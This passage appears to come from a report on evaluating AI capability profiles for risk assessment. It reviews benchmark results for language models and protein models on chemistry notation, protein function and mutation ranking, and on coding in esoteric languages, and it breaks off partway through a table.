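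The scores for relating structure to properties are better evidence of a narrow strength, since that category has 78 points and all ten models did much better in it than they did overall. Ring-1T and Ling-1T are trillion-parameter models from the same developer, but only Ring-1T uses extended reasoning. Ring-1T scored 5.1% at generating structures and Ling-1T scored 0.3%, but the two were practically equal on properties.

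Some of the gap between scores on properties and structures may come from the marking. A single wrong character can leave a SMILES answer with no marks, whereas a partly correct written explanation can earn up to half marks.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same scope score, 21.5% and 21.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on recognising reactions, generating structures and calculation, and GPT-5 was ahead on the other three. Most of these differences are only a few points, so they only hint at different profiles. Hu and colleagues also cite GPT-5's higher depth score as a sign that it handles complex problems better, but its lead is about 5 depth points out of 524, less than the 12 a model earns for finishing a single six-point bundle.

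GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on how the benchmark weights its six categories. Questions that involve generating structures carry 172 of the 262 points, about two-thirds. If all the categories counted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead with an average of 24.7% to GPT-5's 24.1%. Hu and colleagues calculate that differences in SMILES performance account for about 82% of the variance in overall scores. The overall score therefore mostly reflects how well each model writes molecules as text, rather than its chemical knowledge in general.

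The expert baseline on ChemInsight is 36.3%, not far above Gemini 3 Pro's score. Hu and colleagues don't report how many people took the test, how long they had or whether they could look things up. In describing the questions' difficulty, they define experts as chemistry majors at top-ranked universities, so the 36.3% may be a score for good students. They also don't break down expert scores by category, so it is unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro's 54.8% on calculation is strong or weak relative to people.

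A separate set of 50 single-step questions tests basic skills one at a time. Reasoning models scored about 90% on predicting properties. Across all models, accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 78.8% on converting common names into systematic ones, and from 29.4% to 56.6% on converting common names into SMILES.

Hu and colleagues note that people, search engines and ordinary chemistry software can answer nearly all of the single-step questions correctly. A low score on writing structures is therefore a poor reason to judge a model safe.

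### How much of the weakness is notation

Hu and colleagues conclude that understanding and writing SMILES strings is the main bottleneck. That could mean the models lack knowledge of the structure, or that they have that knowledge but make mistakes while writing the string.

Runcie and colleagues separated the two possibilities by having models also answer in MolJSON, a plain list of a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them. Unlike SMILES, MolJSON doesn't require the writer to choose a path through the molecule or keep track of parentheses. On 9,201 molecules, GPT-5 turned systematic names into correct SMILES 43.7% of the time and into correct MolJSON 71.0% of the time. So SMILES notation accounts for a large part of the weakness, but 29% of the MolJSON answers were still wrong.

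Reading SMILES was much less of a problem. GPT-5 converted SMILES into MolJSON with 92.3% accuracy. The AI developer Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.7 was at least as good as dedicated software at predicting a molecule's spectra from its SMILES string, although it tested only 20 compounds.

*MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (2026) found an even larger effect with a different explicit format. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.0% on working out molecular formulas with SMILES and 80.0% with this format. An evaluator who tested only with SMILES would have recorded a near-total inability that a change of format mostly removes. The choice of notation is therefore part of elicitation, like the choice of programming language in a coding test.

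### Predicting what a molecule does

By mid-2026, models had become good at writing a molecule's structure when given a related one to modify. *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (Su, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro by giving each the structure of a related molecule and a description in words of how to change it, such as replacing one atom with another. The test withheld the target's name and SMILES string to keep the models from simply recalling facts about a familiar compound.

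As a check, Su and colleagues asked the models to write out the target structure. The models got 86% to 100% of the structures right, depending on the model and the set of molecules. So when a model made a bad prediction about the target, it usually wasn't because the description was too vague to identify the molecule.

The predictions covered smells, activity against disease targets, the starting materials of reactions, and reaction yield, which is the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. Su and colleagues first ran these tasks in the ordinary way, with the target visible. The models' average errors on yield ranged from 32 to 56 percentage points, while always guessing the average yield would have given an average error of only 22.

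This comparison is a little unfair to the models, since a person who guesses the average already knows what it is. When Su and colleagues gave the models the true yield of a closely related reaction, the errors of three of the four dropped to between 17.5 and 20.5 points, while DeepSeek's was still 37.6. The models therefore failed at least partly because they didn't know what yields are typical in that set of experiments. But even with this strong clue, those three models did only slightly better than guessing the average every time.

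Su and colleagues then replaced the related reaction's true yield with a false one. Between 61% and 98% of the models' predictions moved in the same direction as the false number. This isn't an error in reasoning on its own, because nobody had told the models that the number was false and a related reaction's yield is reasonable to consider.

The yes-or-no questions about activity against disease targets give clearer evidence of copying. When shown the related molecule's true label, Claude Opus 4.8 got every question right where the two molecules had the same label and every question wrong where the labels differed, which is exactly what copying the label all 378 times would produce. When Su and colleagues reversed the labels, more than 90% of its answers switched to match. The other models copied less, and DeepSeek switched in only 20% to 36% of cases. Copying was also weak in one of the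 two smell tasks.

Similar molecules usually have similar properties, so copying would often work on an ordinary test. Su and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so copying did no better than chance. A high score on an ordinary benchmark may therefore not carry over to cases where a small change in structure makes a large difference.

Predicting an experimental result is also hard for somewhat newer models. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which generally did well on questions about molecular properties. Wang and colleagues also asked whether particular reactions had worked, using unpublished results from their own company's laboratory. The questions covered eight classes of reaction, each with 40 successes and 40 failures. A simple statistical model beat every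 language model in every class, except for Claude Opus 5 in one class. More reasoning didn't help significantly, although it had helped in every category of ChemIQ.

The baseline again had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues fitted it to other data from the same laboratory. That also makes this weakness harder to work around than trouble with SMILES, because anyone can download software that writes SMILES, but few people have a company's private records of which reactions failed.

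The word "properties" covers quite different abilities in these tests. The single-step questions in ChemInsight are about facts found in databases, and those from Wang and colleagues are about values that can be calculated from the structure, such as molecular weight or the number of rings. Models did well on both. Su and colleagues asked about activity that had to be measured in a laboratory, and most of the models' scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing, even when the models were shown the target molecule. A capability profile with a single score for "properties" would average a strength and a weakness.

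### Did the weak point move?

Arranged by the age of the models, these results seem to show steady progress, though that reading may be misleading. On that reading, models could barely name a molecule in early 2025, could name many later that year but often failed to write the structure, and by mid-2026 could write structures but were weak at predicting what happens in an experiment.

The tests differ too much to support all of that. Scores were 86% to 100% in the study by Su and colleagues and 29.4% to 56.6% in ChemInsight, but the tasks are not equally hard. A model that starts with a related molecule can copy most of the SMILES string and change a few characters, while a model that starts with a common name has to remember which molecule it refers to and write the whole string. Even the same model can score very differently on different tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 50% on ChemIQ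 and 21.2% on ChemInsight.

Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. On ChemInsight, Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, roughly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for generating structures (from 10.6% to 20.2%) and recognising reactions (from 10.0% to 21.7%), while the score for relating structure to properties fell slightly, from 42.1% to 39.6%. Structure generation was still one of Gemini 3 Pro's three worst categories.

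Naming seems to have improved too. On its lowest reasoning setting, o3-mini turned 10% of ChemIQ's SMILES strings into correct names. GPT-5, also on a low setting, scored 43.5% in the later study by Runcie and colleagues. Both studies checked the names with the same parsing program, but they used different molecules of broadly similar size.

No such comparison exists for predicting yields or whether a reaction works, because ChemIQ and ChemInsight didn't cover either task. Models from 2025 may well have been just as bad at them, with the weakness going unnoticed until someone tested for it. The evidence does show that the weakness lasted through at least one round of new releases. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are also in the study by Su and colleagues, alongside the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Apart from one success by Opus 5, both the older and newer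 models did worse than the baseline.

Developers have since released stronger models, so the low scores in this section are not a guide to what the best models can do now. ChemInsight is especially dated because the best-scoring model it tested, Gemini 3 Pro, came out a year before the paper, which is from November 2026. According to Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 leads on most of the company's life-science benchmarks, including one in organic chemistry.

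Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results on structures in *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* They gave nine models 300 drawings of molecules and asked for the 3D position of every atom. The models could write and run code, and could inspect and correct their structures. GPT-6 Astra got 76.0% right, GPT-6.1 Sol got 71.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 54.0%. The lowest score was 25.0%.

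All nine models did worst on structures taken from research papers. Most of these structures contain a metal atom. The models averaged 41.1% on them, compared with 67.1% on natural products, which are complex organic molecules. The structures from papers also tend to be larger, and success fell as size increased, so Xu and colleagues can't say how much of the difference comes from the metals.

The weakness on metal compounds could be new or very old. ChemIQ used drug-like organic molecules, ChemInsight concentrates on organic chemistry, and Runcie and colleagues left out inorganic elements when they tested MolJSON. Older models might have done even worse on metal compounds, but these tests would not have shown it. Tool use is another difference, since a model that can run chemistry software doesn't need to write a perfect string unaided.

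To find out whether a weakness persists, evaluators would have to give each new model and some of the old ones the same types of question, with the same tools and marking. ChemIQ is well suited to this because a program can generate new questions of the same kind, so models will not have seen the answers in training. Reaction outcomes are harder to test repeatedly because someone has to run reactions in a laboratory for every new set of questions.

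## Proteins: results by task and by organism group

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write each of the twenty standard amino acids as a letter, so a protein can be given to a model as text, much like a SMILES string. Two very different kinds of model work with this text.

General language models, such as GPT-5, learn mostly from human writing. A user can paste in a protein sequence and ask what the protein does. Protein language models learn from large databases of protein sequences. *CoPeP* (Patil, Malviya and colleagues, 2026) explains the analogy behind the name, in which amino acids are the letters, functional regions are the words and whole proteins are the sentences. A protein language model estimates how likely each amino acid is at each position, which shows how natural a sequence looks, but it can't take a question as input. Alex Carlin's *The problem with ProteinGym*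 gives the example of ESM, a well-known family of these models, which can't be told which molecule an enzyme is meant to act on.

A test of one kind of model is therefore a poor guide to the other. GPT-5 could answer many questions about proteins correctly and still be poor at predicting the effect of a small change to a sequence. A protein language model could predict such effects well without being able to state any facts about proteins. The two can also be used together, since an agent can run protein design tools.

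### Questions about new proteins

*LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) tested 17 models that can answer questions in words. It uses proteins that the public database UniProt first released after 1 January 2025, so that models would be unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each question in its 12 tasks gives the protein's sequence and four possible answers, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

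GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 60.65%. The table gives its score on each task, next to the best score by any of the 17 models.

| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Best of 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active site (the amino acids that take part in the reaction) | 146 | 84.93% | 84.93% |
| Catalytic activity (the reaction the protein speeds up) | 200 | 79.50% | 79.50% |
| Molecular function | 195 | 75.90% | 75.90% |
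| Transmembrane regions (parts that cross a cell membrane) | 134 | 75.37% | 79.10% |
| Cellular component (where in the cell it is found) | 196 | 73.98% | 73.98% |
| Biological process | 193 | 68.91% | 68.91% |
| Motif position (where a characteristic short pattern occurs) | 52 | 61.54% | 63.46% |
| Cofactor (a helper molecule or metal ion it needs) | 186 | 57.53% | 59.14% |
| Optimal pH | 54 | 46.30% | 50.00% |
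| Pathway | 200 | 30.50% | 30.50% |
| EC number (a standard code for the type of enzyme) | 200 | 24.00% | 31.00% |
| Thermal adaptation (whether its organism prefers cold, moderate or hot conditions) | 41 | 17.07% | 36.59% |

GPT-5's scores range from 84.93% on active sites to 17.07% on thermal adaptation. The overall score counts every question equally, and only 41 of the 1,797 questions are about thermal adaptation. If GPT-5 had answered all 41 correctly, its overall score would have risen only to about 62.5%.

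The 17.07% is 7 correct answers out of 41. Someone guessing at random would do that badly or worse about one time in six, so the score doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than chance. Rong and colleagues also found that models' scores on thermal adaptation and optimal pH were almost unrelated to their scores on the other tasks. They conclude that reasoning about a whole protein's properties is a separate ability. That may be right, but these tasks have few questions, and the resulting random error in the scores would also weaken the relationship.

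The EC number result is more reliable because it rests on 200 questions, but it is hard to interpret. GPT-5's 24.00% is no better than guessing. The best score, 31.00%, isn't much evidence of ability either, because if 17 models guessed, it wouldn't be surprising for one to score that high. Rong and colleagues suggest that the task is hard because it requires understanding catalysis as a dynamic process. But GPT-5 got 79.50% when it had to choose the reaction itself, written as a chemical equation, and an EC number is mainly a code for the reaction. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from the code, just as some of the apparent weakness in chemistry came from SMILES notation. New enzymes can also have codes that were assigned too recently to be in a model's training data.

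Some of the pathway scores are far below the 25% expected from random guessing. DeepSeek R1 got 8.50%, or 17 of 200, which is too low to be bad luck. Perhaps the wrong options often seemed more plausible than the right one, or perhaps something was wrong with the questions or the way the answers were extracted. An evaluator who saw such a score in a risk evaluation should read the individual answers before recording a narrow weakness.

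### Old proteins and new ones

To check whether using proteins from 2025 affected the scores, Rong and colleagues tested five models on proteins from 2020, using five of the 12 tasks. All five models scored higher on the older proteins in all five tasks. On EC numbers, GPT-5 scored 65.50% for the 2020 proteins and 24.00% for the 2025 ones. Its average across the five tasks was 66.76% for the 2020 proteins and 38.47% for the 2025 ones.

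Rong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised facts about the older proteins. Memorisation is probably a large part of the explanation, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of harder questions. Recently characterised proteins may be less like the well-studied ones, which would make questions about them harder even for a model that had memorised nothing.

Benchmark designers who want to measure reasoning have good reason to exclude memorised answers. Those answers still matter to a risk evaluator, because a correct answer helps a user equally whether the model recalled it or worked it out. A capability profile could list scores for both old and new proteins. The scores for new proteins would understate what the model can contribute to a threat pathway that depends on knowledge of well-studied proteins, and the scores for old proteins would overstate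 it if the pathway depends on proteins that nobody has described yet.

### Specialised models and structure images

Three of the 17 models were language models that their developers had specialised to answer questions about proteins or biomedicine. None of the three scored above 32% overall, while GPT-5 scored 60.65%. Size accounts for some of this gap, since the specialised models have between 8 and 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the leading general models are probably much larger. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, also outscored them, at 39.17%.

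The specialised models also had trouble with the answer format. Two of the three, Evolla and BioMedGPT-R1, never used it. Rong and colleagues then showed Evolla and EvoLlama, the third specialised model, an example of a good response for each task. EvoLlama had used the right format in 40% to 85% of its answers, depending on the task. With the examples, it did so in nearly 100%, and its overall score rose from 24.26% to 30.00%. Evolla's score barely changed. So poor elicitation explains part of EvoLlama's low score, but not most of the gap with GPT-5.

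The benchmark didn't include any protein language models that work only with sequences, so these results don't apply to them. It is fair to say that specialised models did worse than general ones at question answering, but it would be a serious mistake to read this as a finding about biological AI models in general.

Rong and colleagues also tested whether showing models a protein's three-dimensional shape improves their answers. Eight general models answered the same questions with and without six images showing each protein's predicted structure from different sides. Four models did better with the images and four did worse. GPT-5's score hardly changed (60.65% with images and 60.49% without). Adding the images raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 43.85% to 47.97% and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 51.47% to 47.58%.

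In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified an enzyme's family from patterns in the sequence, but when it was also given the images, it decided that the overall shape looked like a different kind of enzyme. Rong and colleagues suspect that models trained on everyday pictures have trouble interpreting scientific ones. Newer models may be better at this. Giving a model more information can lower its score, so it makes sense for evaluators to test with and without the extra input. Keeping the higher score will overstate ability a little, since some of the difference is chance, but overstating ability is usually the safer error in a risk evaluation.

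### What the benchmark left out

The 12 tasks are about single proteins. Rong and colleagues say that the benchmark doesn't cover how proteins interact with each other, how small molecules attach to proteins, or how mutations change what a protein does.

A test added later has 195 questions on interactions between proteins and small molecules. GPT-5 scored 42.05% on it, 18.6 points below its average on the original tasks, and 16 of the 17 models scored below their own averages. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 44.61%, beating GPT-5 despite trailing it by more than 20 points on the original benchmark. The original overall score therefore poorly predicted which model would do best on a task outside that benchmark.

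The benchmark also has no expert baseline, so it is unclear whether GPT-5's 57.53% on cofactors, for example, is worse than a specialist would score given only the sequence.

### ProteinGym

*ProteinGym* (Notin, Kollasch and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, still widely used, that mainly tests how well models that score sequences predict the effects of mutations. Its largest part draws on 217 sets of laboratory measurements. For each set, scientists made many versions of a protein, each with one or more amino acids replaced, and measured how well each version worked. Depending on the experiment, that could mean how stable the protein was, how strongly it attached to another molecule, or how well cells that depended on it grew. Together, the sets cover about 2.4 million altered sequences.

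A protein language model was not trained on these measurements. It scores each altered sequence by how probable the sequence is compared with the original. The idea is that evolution tends to remove changes that damage a protein, so a sequence with a low score probably works less well.

The model's scores and the laboratory's measurements are in different units, so ProteinGym compares only their order. It uses Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the n altered proteins from best to worst by measurement, rank them again by the model's scores, and let d be the difference between a protein's two ranks. If there are no ties,

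ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose there are five altered proteins, and the model ranks the best one fourth but has the other four in the right order. One protein is three places off and three are one place off, so Σd² = 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4.

That is close to the average for ESM2, a protein language model that its developers described in 2023. *Protriever* (Weitzman, Groth and colleagues, 2025) lists ESM2's average across all 217 sets as 0.405, which does not mean that 40.5% of its predictions are correct. A much simpler statistical method that treats each position in a protein separately averages 0.359.

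Notin and colleagues first average the sets that measure similar properties and then average those results, so that a property with many experiments, such as stability, doesn't dominate the overall average. This sensibly balances the benchmark by type of measurement, but it doesn't balance it by type of organism.

### ESM2 on human and viral proteins

Weitzman and colleagues also break the results down by the organism each protein comes from. ESM2 has a correlation of 0.442 on human proteins, 0.477 on proteins from other eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi), 0.458 on proteins from prokaryotes such as bacteria, and 0.294 on viral proteins. The overall correlation of 0.405 is well above the figure for viral proteins and somewhat below the other three.

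These correlations can be converted into how often ESM2, given two random altered versions of the same protein, gives the higher score to the one that works better. If the scores and measurements follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the correlation of 0.442 for human proteins means it does so about 65% of the time, and the 0.294 for viral proteins means about 60%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. By this measure ESM2 is clearly worse on the viral proteins, though it wasn't especially reliable on the human ones.

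Chance is unlikely to explain all of the 0.148 difference between ESM2's human and viral scores. *Expert-guided protein language models enable accurate and blazingly fast fitness prediction* gives a 95% confidence interval of ±0.021 for another system's average over the 217 sets. Only 28 of the sets are viral, and they cover 26 proteins. If results vary as much among the viral sets as across the whole benchmark, the interval for the viral average would be about ±0.06.

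The number of known sequences related to a protein may help to explain it. Weitzman and colleagues group proteins by this number, adjusted for the protein's length. ESM2's correlation is 0.336 for proteins with few known relatives, 0.423 for those with a medium number and 0.485 for those with many. This makes sense because a model can learn from thousands of natural variants which positions in a protein vary freely and which hardly ever change. With only a few examples, it has much less to learn from.

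But a shortage of relatives may not fully explain ESM2's score of 0.294 on viral proteins, which is lower than its average for proteins with few relatives. The published tables break down results by organism group and by number of relatives separately, so they don't show how ESM2 does on viral and non-viral proteins with equally many relatives.

Most of the other systems don't share this weakness. The same table lists eleven, and for nine of them the human and viral correlations are within 0.04 of each other. Some of those nine are older than ESM2, so gradual progress in the field doesn't explain the difference. An evaluator who had tested only ESM2 could easily have mistaken its weakness for a limit on what protein models could do.

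### Are common groups easier?

Patil and colleagues found little evidence that protein language models do best on the organisms that biologists study most. Their benchmark, CoPeP, tests ways of updating these models as sequence databases change from year to year. One of its tests uses 10,000 experimentally supported proteins from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and eukaryotes.

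Perplexity is based on how much probability a model gives to the correct amino acids when some are hidden. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely amino acids, so lower is better. Eukaryotes dominate the test set, and humans and mice are especially common, yet perplexity was much lower for bacteria than for eukaryotes. Models were also not significantly better on the more common organisms within each broad group.

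This is a useful warning against guessing a model's weaknesses from how familiar an organism is. It doesn't contradict the ESM2 results. The test set has no viruses, and an organism may be more or less common there than in the training data. The number of proteins known from an organism also differs from the number of known relatives of one protein, since a human protein can have few known relatives and a protein from an obscure bacterium can have thousands.

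Good perplexity also doesn't guarantee that a model ranks mutations well. In CoPeP, the training method with the best perplexity scored well below several others on ProteinGym. Patil and colleagues suggest that this method favours sequences that have stayed in the database for many years, which helps on a test set of well-studied proteins but may not help predict the effects of individual mutations.

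### Reading a low correlation

Suppose a protein model has a correlation of 0.3 in one group of organisms and 0.45 in the others. The most obvious explanation is that the model may be weaker on the first group, but the laboratory data could also cause the gap.

*Evolutionary Constraints Improve Protein Large Language Model Predictions for Protein Stability* lists several limitations of these experiments. Measurements are noisy, and some experiments can distinguish only a narrow range of effects. Scientists choose proteins that interest them or are practical to work with, so the selection isn't representative. An experiment often measures one property, which may not reflect how well the protein serves the organism. Teams also process their data differently.

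Experimental noise alone can limit a model's score. If scientists repeated an experiment and the two sets of results correlated at only 0.5, even a model that predicted the true values exactly would be expected to score only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). If the experiments for one organism group were noisier, every model would appear to have a narrow weakness there. Noise can't be the main reason for ESM2's low viral score, because most of the other systems had no such gap on the same data. Comparing several models on the same experiments is an easy way to check for this problem.

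An organism group's average score also depends on which experiments it includes. Carlin, who used to build tests for protein models at the biotechnology company Ginkgo, describes ProteinGym as a collection of nearly unrelated tasks. Some experiments measure how well a protein attaches to a particular partner, but a sequence model has no information about the partner. A group with more of these experiments will have a lower average for a reason that has little to do with the organisms. To check for this, an evaluator would need to break down the results by both organism group and measured property, which would leave very few experiments for some combinations.

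If these checks don't explain the gap, the evaluator can conclude that this model, used in this way, ranks the effects of mutations less reliably in that group. That isn't enough to conclude that the group is low-risk, because a user can choose a different model, and in 2025 most of the alternatives in the table didn't have ESM2's weakness. ProteinGym also measures only how well a model ranks mutations, not whether it can answer questions about a protein, plan an experiment or carry out any other stage of a threat pathway. Success at ranking mutations wouldn't show that someone could produce a working protein.

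An average over all the experiments can also hide a narrow strength in one group. Carlin recommends building separate tests for the tasks that matter to the user and choosing more carefully which ProteinGym experiments to average. He was writing about protein designers selecting a model, but a risk evaluator could follow his advice too, provided each group has enough experiments to give a meaningful score.

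## Code: familiar and unfamiliar programming languages

Code is a good subject for studying capability gaps because an evaluator can pose the same problem in several programming languages and check each answer by running it. Most coding benchmarks use Python or another common language. In 2026, researchers at the AI lab Lossfunk tested models on simple problems in very rare languages. In their first study, from March, every model failed nearly all the problems. In their second, from June, one of the same models solved almost every problem under different test conditions.

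### EsoLang-Bench

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. The easiest level includes adding two integers and reversing a string, and the hardest includes multiplying matrices. A program gets credit only if it passes all six tests.

The models had to answer in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as puzzles, jokes or experiments. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, most of which move along a row of memory cells or change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 lays a program out on a grid, where execution can move in any of four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has no variables and builds everything by applying functions to other functions. A Shakespeare program reads like a play in which the characters' compliments and insults set numerical values.

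All five languages can in principle express any algorithm that Python can. One of the researchers also wrote working solutions to most of the problems, using only the documentation the models received and an interpreter to run the code. There is no expert baseline, so nobody knows how many problems an ordinary programmer would solve.

Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 with five prompting strategies. The simplest gave the model a language's documentation and the problem. Another added three solved examples. The other three let the model see how its program had run and revise it up to five times. In one of these the model revised alone, in another a second model call commented as a critic, and in the third separate calls handled planning, writing and criticism.

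In both Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79. The highest score in the esoteric languages was 11.2%, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 by revising its programs alone. The best scores in the other esoteric languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and 0% in Whitespace. In all five languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest 20, if any.

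Solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Extra attempts didn't help much either. GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose from 5.0% to 8.8% when it had eight tries at each problem. Sharma and Chopra interpreted the small gains as a sign of a real limit on what the models could do.

### Rare, difficult or both

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a shortage of training data. Developers don't disclose their training data, so the researchers estimated scarcity by counting the projects tagged with each language's name on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. In May 2026, 684,596 projects had a Python tag, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. By this measure, Python is about 340 to 60,000 times as common as the esoteric languages.

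The count is rough because tagging is optional. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) counted 21.5 million public Python repositories in July 2025, about 31 times the number tagged as Python ten months later. Sharma and Chopra assume that tags undercount every language to the same degree, but people who write Brainfuck for fun may tag their projects more often than professional Python programmers do. The "whitespace" tag could also include tools for tidying ordinary code. The June study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), counted files instead and found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files. Both methods show that these languages are rare, but their estimates for Brainfuck differ by a factor of about 300.

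A more serious objection is that the languages are hard by design. Brainfuck has no named variables, and a program has to read the number 57 as two separate characters and work out its value. A model that had seen plenty of Brainfuck might still write it badly. Sharma and Chopra partly concede this by listing the deliberately exotic syntax as a second cause of the low scores. They reply that difficulty alone doesn't usually reduce models' scores to single digits. Models had by then solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries, and they do well in languages only moderately less common than Python, such as Rust.

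This reply is weaker than it looks because it shows that models can solve hard problems in familiar notation, while the objection is about the notation. Models also did better in Befunge-98, with 86 tagged repositories, than in Brainfuck, with 2,028, so the scores don't closely follow the repository counts.

GPT-5.4's errors suggest that both explanations are partly right. Given only the documentation, it usually wrote valid Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs, but they often gave the wrong output, so it could follow the syntax but failed to keep track of what the program was doing. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of its attempts failed before the program started. Its Whitespace answers contained visible characters, including an introduction in English, although the prompt had told it to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that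 settling the question would require an invented language whose difficulty stayed the same while the amount of training data varied.

### The same problems with a workspace

For the June study, Sharma and colleagues ran six models as agents on the same 80 problems. Each agent worked through a language's problems in order, in a workspace where it could edit files, run programs without limit, and keep its notes and code for later problems. It could submit up to three answers per problem for checking against six hidden tests, and was told only how many tests each answer had passed. The models received more feedback in March, including the expected output of every test, but the June agents could write unlimited tests of their own. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

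GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% over the four remaining languages, and Claude Opus 4.6, which wasn't in the first study, averaged 86.9%. The table compares GPT-5.4's scores under three sets of conditions.

| Language | Tagged repositories | Documentation only | Best of the five prompting strategies | Agent with a workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
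| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Unlike most of the chemistry comparisons, this one uses the same model throughout, so new training can't explain the improvement. Luck can't explain it either, since two repeat sessions gave results within one problem of the first in every language. The ceiling that Sharma and Chopra saw in March applied under the conditions they tested, but GPT-5.4 could exceed it for someone using an ordinary coding tool.

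Even under the new conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5 still solved only 5.0% to 6.3% of the Brainfuck problems. Sharma and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could run its programs on each problem, from three times to no limit. As the limit rose, Opus 4.6 did better in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Haiku 4.5's results barely changed. An evaluator therefore can't estimate how a model would perform with tools by testing it without them and adding a standard correction, because the correction would be close to zero for one model and nearly 100 points for another.

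### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing in the unfamiliar language directly. The prompt hadn't suggested this technique, which programmers call metaprogramming.

Opus 4.6 began using generators on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers. It first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that tracked memory cells by name and produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. It reused the Python code on later problems.

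To find out how much this technique mattered, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 then solved 29 of the 80 problems and Opus 4.6 solved 27, compared with 79 and 64 when they could write generators in Python. Generators in JavaScript and Rust also helped. The agents solved 77 and 63 problems with JavaScript, and 79 and 55 with Rust.

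To enforce the ban on generators, the researchers also took away the agents' command line, so some of the drop may come from losing its other uses, such as running scripts that test the agents' programs. Still, GPT-5.4's drop of 50 problems is large enough that losing generators probably accounts for much of it.

Together, the two studies give four scores for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck. It solved 2 problems with documentation alone, 5 with a few rounds of feedback, 29 as an agent that had to write Brainfuck itself, and 79 as an agent that could write generators. An evaluator could have used any of these as the Brainfuck score in a capability profile. Next to the model's perfect score in Python, the first would look like an extreme narrow weakness, but the last wouldn't look like a weakness. The relevant score for a risk evaluation is the one under conditions that a capable user could arrange, which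 in this case takes only a standard coding agent.

Help from another model can also remove a weakness. Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents a written summary of the strategy Opus 4.6 had used, but it made almost no difference. They then added a small library of general helper code from the stronger agents' sessions, without any solutions to the problems.

| Problems solved out of 80 | No help | Written strategy | Strategy and helper code |
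|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Brainfuck: GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Brainfuck: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Befunge-98: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Befunge-98: GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Befunge-98: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's score in Brainfuck. This is an example of the problem that the Frontier Model Forum raised about testing models one at a time. Sonnet 4.6's score of 12 accurately measured what it could do alone, but it would be a poor guide to the model's usefulness once somebody had shared a few files from a stronger model.

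### Languages that people use for work

Programmers don't use Brainfuck for business software, so these results might be weak evidence about ordinary programming. Two other studies tested new languages designed for practical use.

Giagnorio and colleagues tested four models on Gleam, whose first stable version came out in March 2024, and MoonBit, whose compiler became available that December. They translated 227 hard problems into these two languages and seven better-known ones, and gave the models each problem without any documentation. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two open Qwen models, all now far behind the frontier. The table shows the scores of o3-mini, which did best in most of the languages.

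| Language | Public repositories in July 2025 | Problems that o3-mini solved |
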